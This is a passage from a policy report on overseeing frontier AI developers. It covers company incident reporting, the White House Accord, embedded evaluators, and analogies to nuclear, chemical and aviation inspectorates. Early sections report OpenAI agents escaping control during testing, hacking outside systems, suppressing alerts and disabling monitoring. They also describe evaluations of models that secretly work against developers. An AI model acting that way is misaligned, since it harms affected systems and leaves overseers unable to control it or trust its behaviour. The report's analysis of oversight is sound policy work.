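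Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, some employees saw the danger, but executives put other things first. This is the problem predicted by the argument against letting companies judge their own products. An outside supervisor would have helped only if the warnings had reached it.

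Nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents there have been. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to give details of all of them and answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

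The true number could be higher, since a company can only report what it notices. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Ranking developers by their incident counts is also misleading, because a company that looks hard and reports 80 cases may be safer than one that barely looks and reports none.

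OpenAI had ranked first in the White House scoring, and part of its score was for testing its models, but its agents escaped during a test. The scorers had checked whether companies published evidence of testing, which is weak evidence that the tests were safe. The scores also ran only to the end of 2024, and OpenAI's models had changed a great deal since then.

### What the companies did in response

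The companies have also done things that the simple model of developers A and B wouldn't predict. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face attack and let outsiders investigate. It paused some training during 2026 and shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Basu reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". By early December, OpenAI was describing safety tests from its GPT-6.2 system cards, which are its reports on a model's testing.

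Delays like these cost money. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back when the danger looks great enough to threaten their own profits, but fear of lawsuits, new laws or angry customers could also explain them. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, and it didn't need any outside body's approval to start again.

Developers have also allowed some outside checking. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies approved which private information the public report could include.

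In a separate review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of letting its models automate research and development. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version afterwards, which suggests that an invited reviewer can have some influence, at least over what a company writes.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how limited this kind of access can be. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit did the work. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident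 or missing important details. He also said that there weren't yet good ways to understand what large groups of agents were doing together.

More time and a legal right of entry would have helped more with the first problem than with the second. An international inspector with full authority would still have to make sense of the records of hundreds of agents, and the best current tools for doing so make mistakes.

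Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose civil penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major AI lab had found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

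The penalties are small by the industry's standards. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but OpenAI would probably worry more about an order to change its practices or hand over profits.

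### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four layers of control.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and keep them from hacking into systems |
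| Internal team | Check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent organisation assess whether the controls work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from both the internal teams and the outside auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find |

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law later.

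The Accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". It also lets the companies choose their auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and an easy test and still comply with the Accord.

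Even so, the Accord fixes one weakness of the 2023 commitments, which included no way to check whether companies kept them. Under the Accord an outside auditor can check, but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Of the five powers, the auditor can inspect with the company's consent, and the company keeps the powers to authorise a model and to halt work on it.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented the Accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

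### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei had already asked for more in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower development of the most advanced models and proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators.

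These embedded evaluators would follow a model through training and talk to the people building it. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), more than 100 researchers and others set out what would make the arrangement credible. Evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and pay that does not depend on their findings. Each company should have several evaluators with different expertise, and they should be open about their methods and how much access they had.

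Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet one of these conditions. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, Tom's Guide reports. Accenture may still do a good job, but it has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

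The hardest negotiations were about publication. Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that familiar evaluators controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

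Companies have secrets worth protecting. An evaluator who worked at one developer and then at its rival could carry valuable information to the rival. But facts about how a company trains a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous, and the company has an interest in calling them a secret.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ widely.

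| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest training run of a kind that rewards models for good results | METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests pick up behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
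| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models as they train | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI is giving Apollo saved versions of models from different stages of training, along with training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged. This lets Apollo check whether training rewarded a model for undermining its controls, which nobody could establish by questioning the finished model.

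The terms of Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), both restrict and protect Apollo's right to publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes OpenAI's agreement to let it explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the pilot.

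Transluce also published its working conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, so readers of the eventual reports will at least be able to tell some of what the assessors couldn't examine.

Employees have much better access than outside assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported that OpenAI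 acknowledged METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators who rely on staff to point out blind spots will learn less if staff think they could be fired for talking.

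Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge of 12 September. The Accord calls for an independent assessment but doesn't specify how much access the assessor must have. OpenAI made the more demanding pledge at the height of public anger, signed the Accord 17 days later, and then cited the Accord but not the pledge when it announced the programme. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme, calls the assessors credible, and hopes it will lead to the fuller access Altman promised.

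By early December, METR had begun work inside Anthropic with roughly the access Amodei had promised, and OpenAI had agreements for narrower pilots. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks and Apollo's four months. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships, but it doesn't have to renew them. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is judging.

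## What international bodies have done with other dangerous technologies

In some other fields, international inspectors have firmer rights than the invited assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic. Treaties give nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors access to sites around the world, and the international civil aviation body audits governments. The most ambitious plan, for an international body that would own the world's dangerous nuclear plants, failed in 1946.

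### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, ten months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would:

- own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, including any plant making dangerous quantities of bomb material;
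- license and inspect safer work, such as research reactors;
- have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives.

Under Baruch's plan, a state that seized one of the Authority's plants or ran a dangerous project without a licence would face penalties fixed in advance. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions, but he wanted no veto over penalties for these violations.

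The Authority would have held all five powers, from informing to halting, and owned the uranium plants. Ownership was partly a way to make inspection easier. Inspectors would not have to work out what a state's uranium plant was for, because any plant not run by the Authority would break the rules, which Baruch called "an unambiguous danger signal".

Baruch had adapted an earlier report by a committee of American officials and their scientific advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on transparency and cooperation; Baruch added immediate punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point to another change that hurt the Soviet Union. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little in the early stages and could pull out partway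 through without losing much.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months. In February 1947 he objected that the American plan would give one country a monopoly, let an international authority own and manage plants, and violate the UN Charter by removing the veto (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). But he accepted inspection, and majority votes within the inspectorate, as long as the Security Council kept control of sanctions.

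The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone had a tested way to check that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own.

Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American government had also lost hope by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. The Commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the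 Security Council stopped it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Researchers who apply this history to AI mostly treat it as a warning. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them argues that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise the same objection to a treaty that froze AI development while American companies were ahead.

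### How nuclear safeguards work

In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much weaker body, which became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. It doesn't own the world's nuclear plants. It checks that countries aren't diverting material from them to make weapons. Since 1970, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has required members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material. These checks, known as safeguards, have five steps:

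1. **Declaration.** The state lists its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant.
2. **Accounting.** Plant operators measure the material that arrives, leaves and stays, and the state reports the figures.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.
4. **Report to the Board.** The IAEA's staff draw a conclusion about each state every year. If they suspect a breach, they report it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and decides by vote.
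5. **Referral.** The Board can report a breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member uses its veto.

The inspectors work to fixed quantities and times. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the IAEA's values. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

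| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the times reflect how long it would take to turn each material into part of a bomb. A thief could nearly finish this work within weeks using separated plutonium, while low-enriched uranium needs much more work.

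To check for missing material, inspectors add arrivals to the opening stock, then subtract departures and the closing stock. The result should be zero if nothing is missing, but measurements are never exact. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and the typical error is 1 percent. With one stocktake a year, the typical error is 8 kg, so the theft of 8 kg, which is one "significant quantity", could pass for a measurement error. With monthly stocktakes, each calculation covers about 67 kg and the typical error falls to about 0.67 kg. A sudden loss of 8 kg would then stand out, but someone who took the same amount over a year, at 0.67 kg a month, would be much harder to catch. This is one reason inspectors also need seals and cameras.

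In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 190 states, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* (2025). The agency reached a conclusion about 175 of these states. The other 15 had an old agreement for countries with little nuclear material, which gives inspectors too few rights for them to reach a conclusion.

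The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers face much lighter inspections than other states. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors check only selected facilities there. Two of the five, the United States and China, are also home to the leading AI developers. The IAEA therefore has little experience of imposing full inspections on the states that would matter most for AI.

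Rival countries can also inspect each other. Argentina and Brazil do this through a joint agency, alongside the IAEA's checks, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited regularly during the 1980s, but they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex that the earlier inspectors had been visiting.

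The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997. It requires a state to report more of its nuclear activities, including research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can go to more places at short notice and take swabs, which may pick up tiny particles from undeclared work. But states can refuse to sign. In a brochure from about 2021, the IAEA counted 136 states with the protocol in force and admitted that funding for safeguards hadn't kept up with demand.

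North Korea was a different kind of failure, because inspectors noticed the problem 14 years before the country tested a bomb, but nobody with enough power was willing to do what was needed to stop it. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium samples didn't match its declaration. North Korea refused them access to two suspicious sites, and the Board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the programme the following year, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

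The IAEA has had questions about possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran since 2019. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. Iran then passed a law that put conditions on its cooperation with inspectors. *U.S. Statement* (2025) called those conditions undue.

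The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran on 30 July that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. In November, its director general said inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but that more work was needed to restore full inspections. By then, inspectors had been unable to verify the stock for five months.

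International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections work best when a state has declared its nuclear material and lets inspectors in. The Additional Protocol improves inspectors' chances of finding what a state hasn't declared, but the IAEA has no force of its own to use against a state that refuses them entry.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and bans a whole class of weapons for every member. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance from The Hague. Unlike the NPT, which recognises five nuclear powers, the convention exempts no member, so the United States and Russia had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under inspection like any other member.

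Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared just over 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors checked the weapons against these declarations and monitored the plants that destroyed them. The United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. This is probably the best example of international inspectors verifying that powerful states have given up something dangerous.

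The OPCW also inspects private chemical plants that make or use substances on its lists. Many of these substances have ordinary industrial uses, so the treaty requires plants to report them only above set quantities. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, partly because countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that state's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 states, vote to stop it within 12 hours, so no single country has a veto. The inspected state can cover equipment or papers unrelated to chemical weapons. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the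 site.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection of another member, so the power to request one adds very little to the chance of catching a cheat. An accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accused could also use the days before entry to clean up, then demand an inspection of the accuser in return.

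Syria shows how quickly an existing inspectorate can act. A sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, about six weeks after the attack. By the following June, the last of some 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

But Syria hadn't declared everything. Another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end their mandate. OPCW members responded in 2018 by voting to give the organisation its own team to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These were considerable steps for a technical body, but neither removed the weapons. The OPCW could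 search properly for what was left only after the government fell in December 2024.

### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for international flights but doesn't supervise airlines. Each state puts the standards into its own law, licenses its pilots and airlines, and inspects them. ICAO audits the states, checking, for example, whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a way to make airlines fix problems. It can publish a warning about a serious weakness but has no power to ground aeroplanes.

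When the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes a warning about a country's aviation regulator, other countries can limit that country's airlines' access to their markets. This puts pressure on the country to fix the problem, as fines or sanctions would elsewhere. In 2015 ICAO published such a warning about Thailand, whose regulator had not properly checked its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded its rating of Thailand's regulator. Thailand created a new regulator and checked its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017.

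This approach requires less of states than nuclear inspection because the national regulator remains in charge, but it depends heavily on that regulator. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the design approval to Boeing. ICAO audits each country's system of regulation, not each new aircraft, so its audits gave little protection against a serious mistake by a respected regulator. A similar body for AI could rate American rules highly while an American company released an unsafe model.

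### How long each body took

The number of years depends on the starting point. In this table, it runs from the first official proposal that led fairly directly to each body until that body's inspectors or auditors began work.

| Body | First proposal | First inspections | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch's Authority | 1946 | Never | |
| IAEA | 1953, Eisenhower's speech | 1962, a reactor in Norway | 9 |
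| OPCW | 1984, an American draft treaty | 1997 | 13 |
| ICAO | 1944, its founding conference | 1999, compulsory audits of states | 55 |

ICAO's figure is a little unfair because it was setting standards by the late 1940s, though states went without compulsory audits for half a century. The IAEA's figure is generous because its early inspections covered only particular plants and materials. Full checks under the NPT began in the 1970s.

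Finland and the other signatories asked for an AI institution in September 2026. If it took as long to set up as the IAEA did, its first inspectors would start work in 2035, and the models they were meant to inspect would be long out of date. The OPCW could get to Syria in six weeks because it already had inspectors, laboratories and agreed procedures. States could similarly save time by setting up a small AI inspectorate before they agree on its emergency powers.

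### Uranium, chips and model weights

Nuclear technology and AI both have peaceful and military uses, and both could cause harm on a huge scale. But Hatz lists many differences. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it gives researchers concepts to use, shows what probably won't work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

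That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify copying a particular inspection method, because the method has to suit what inspectors are trying to control.

Nuclear accounting would not work for model weights. It detects stolen plutonium because the theft reduces the stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a single drive, and someone could copy it in less than half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

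The IAEA's detection times also don't suit AI. The agency can take a month to detect stolen nuclear material because the thief still has to build a bomb. Someone who steals a model and already has suitable computers could be running it the same day. Once a developer publishes the weights, inspectors have nothing left to guard. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models.

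Chips are much closer to uranium because they are physical objects, training a leading model takes a great many of them, and very few companies can make the best ones. Gomes describes the industry as essentially Nvidia, which designs the chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes them. For these reasons, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the IAEA and OPCW as models for controlling compute.

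One can even work out something like a significant quantity for chips. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a developer would need roughly 3,200 such chips to reach the EU's threshold in that time. An inspector who knew where the chips were and came every month would have a fair chance of catching a training run of that length.

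The number would change over time, though, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous as it was decades ago. If developers halved the compute needed, 1,600 chips would be enough. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the threshold regularly.

Chips are also easier to hide than uranium. They give off no radiation, and businesses use them for many harmless purposes. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for the example above if they all ended up in one place. Training one of today's leading models takes far more chips, and a data centre big enough to do it would be harder to conceal.

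The OPCW inspects private chemical plants, and the IAEA inspects privately owned nuclear power stations. In both cases the treaty binds the state, and the state requires the company to let inspectors in. The fact that private companies build AI is therefore a weaker objection to international oversight than it first appears, although Zaidi and Dafoe rightly point out that governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades.

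A more serious difference is what states would give up. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after any attack. Such a country can accept limits without losing much. AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful, so a government that agreed to a limit could worry that it was giving up a growing advantage. Hatz cites a related argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China would need a similar shared interest in limiting AI.

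### What four cases can prove

Great powers have destroyed a whole class of weapons under inspection by the OPCW. However, signing a treaty with inspections was not enough to stop determined governments in Iraq and North Korea from pursuing weapons it banned.

Four cases are weak evidence of how likely a new body is to succeed. If success means getting as far as working inspections, three of the four bodies succeeded. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 19 to 99 percent. They aren't a random sample, because people remember the bodies that still exist. The treaty banning biological weapons has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectorate.

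It is also hard to know how much the inspectors helped. In 1963, US President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. Safeguards probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies, the cost of building a bomb, and pressure from the superpowers.

The Baruch Plan is a single case, and one large shock could have changed its outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore recommend paying less attention to the final result than to the decisions along the way. Negotiators of an AI treaty can, for example, check their own drafts for the order in which each side would have to take risks. They don't need a large sample to see that China would object to opening its data centres while American ones stayed closed.

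## Proposed designs for an international oversight body

As of early December 2026, no group of states had tried any of the proposed international bodies for supervising AI developers. There are plenty of proposals to choose from. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 and sorted them into seven models, according to what the new body would do:

- build scientific consensus on AI;
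- build political consensus and set informal norms;
- coordinate national policies and regulations;
- enforce standards or restrictions;
- keep things stable in a crisis and respond to emergencies;
- carry out joint research;
- share AI's benefits, or access to it.

A scientific panel only informs, which is the weakest of the five powers. A body that coordinates regulation sets standards, and one that enforces restrictions might also inspect, authorise and halt. Joint research and shared access don't limit what a developer can do, so they aren't on this scale, but they still matter to oversight because a state might accept limits in return for access to good AI.

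Many of the proposals copy decades-old organisations. Maas and Villalobos warn that this can mean underestimating how much has changed, because governments now often prefer to extend existing rules or sign non-binding agreements.

### Panels and standards agencies

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes four possible bodies. Five of its 11 authors were employees or contractors of Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies that such bodies would oversee.

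| Body | What it would do | Strongest power over developers | Existing model | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Publish an agreed scientific view of risks and benefits | Inform | The UN's climate panel | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | Set standards, perhaps inspect | ICAO and the IAEA | Slow, and states may not join |
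| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and give members access | None | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Could spread dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading safety researchers computing power and access to models | None | CERN, the European physics laboratory | May not get the models, and could draw researchers away from developers |

The UN's scientific panel on AI already does much of what the Commission would do. The climate panel has an easier job, though. A recent climate assessment by 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, while there is much less research on the risks of advanced AI. A critic quoted by Maas and Villalobos points out that the climate panel also followed almost two decades of earlier international assessments. And climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without a company's permission, whereas much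 of the evidence about AI models belongs to the companies that make them.

Ho and colleagues doubt that a commission with broad political membership could reach a scientific consensus quickly enough to be useful. They suggest that smaller, less formal expert panels may work better.

The proposed Governance Organization could check compliance in three ways. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could check whether each state has adopted and enforced good rules, as ICAO does for aviation. Or it could find and inspect large data centres, which is closer to what the IAEA does. Each method reveals more than the one before it but is harder to get states to accept.

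Chesterman and Hall propose an agency that would inform and set standards, host the existing network of government AI institutes, and provide a place to share information about dangerous models. They name Britain, France, Singapore and India among the countries that could start it.

A body that starts with weak powers might gain stronger ones later. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an international organisation that would begin as a forum for policy debates and regulate more as support grew. It concluded that AI would ultimately need a regulator with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. This is a sensible way to start, but the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) took about half a century to go from setting standards to compulsory audits. A treaty could shorten that delay by setting a date for the first inspections.

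### Certifying countries instead of companies

In jurisdictional certification, an international body certifies a country's regulation of AI and leaves the supervision of companies to that country. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, based the idea on ICAO, the UN's shipping agency and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. A shorter account by Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, sets out how the scheme would begin. It would work like this:

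1. A few states create an International AI Organization (IAIO) and agree on minimum standards for regulating AI.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the companies.
3. The IAIO checks whether the law meets the standards and whether the state enforces it, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified states. They can also stop selling them AI chips.

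The IAIO can't give companies orders, but if a country's regulator lets a company release a model without testing it, the IAIO can withdraw that country's certificate. The company would then lose customers in every certified country and might also lose its supply of chips.

The hard part of any trade ban is getting countries to apply it, since each would prefer that others bear the cost. In the stronger version of the scheme, a state must write the bans into its own law to get a certificate, and it risks losing that certificate if it ignores them.

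For example, suppose ten certified countries each earn 10 a year from AI trade with each of the others, and country A loses its certificate. Country C could keep its 10 from A by ignoring the ban on AI trade with A. But it would then lose its own certificate and the 80 it earns from the other eight countries, so it earns more by applying the ban. The members could avoid enforcing the rules only by agreeing together to change them. Trager and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual problem, in which states have to act together to enforce a rule.

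The result changes if A is much bigger than the others. If C earns 100 from trade with A, it is better off losing the 80 and continuing to trade with A. According to figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China has about 15 percent. The IAIO could therefore put real pressure on most countries, but much less on the United States and China, which matter most. It would probably need at least one of them as a founding member.

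Certification protects companies' secrets better than international inspection, because only the national regulator has to inspect the company. Trager and colleagues think that this would make the scheme more acceptable to countries with leading developers and that a nearby regulator could respond faster. Poorer countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them. Its board would include countries with and without frontier developers, as well as technical experts and civil society groups.

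The scheme covers only civilian AI, on the expectation that the most serious risks will appear first in private companies and that military arms control would take longer. But an intelligence agency might want to build its own model that can break into foreign networks, and the IAIO would have no authority over it.

It may also be hard to decide which goods the import ban covers. A foreign chatbot is an easy case, but a car is much harder if its maker used an uncertified model to write some of its software. A customs officer also couldn't tell by looking at the car that such a model had been used.

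Some evidence suggests that states will follow international standards to protect their own interests. Ho and colleagues note that many countries adopt the Financial Action Task Force's rules without being full members. In 2023, Trager and colleagues called for a global summit to set milestones for the new regime, with agreement on its structure within six months. The International AI Organization (IAIO) they proposed still doesn't exist.

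### An inspectorate like the IAEA

An AI inspectorate would work much like IAEA safeguards. States would declare their large data centres and training runs. Inspectors would check them, test models and report breaches to a board of member states. Members would probably pay for it through regular contributions, as IAEA members do.

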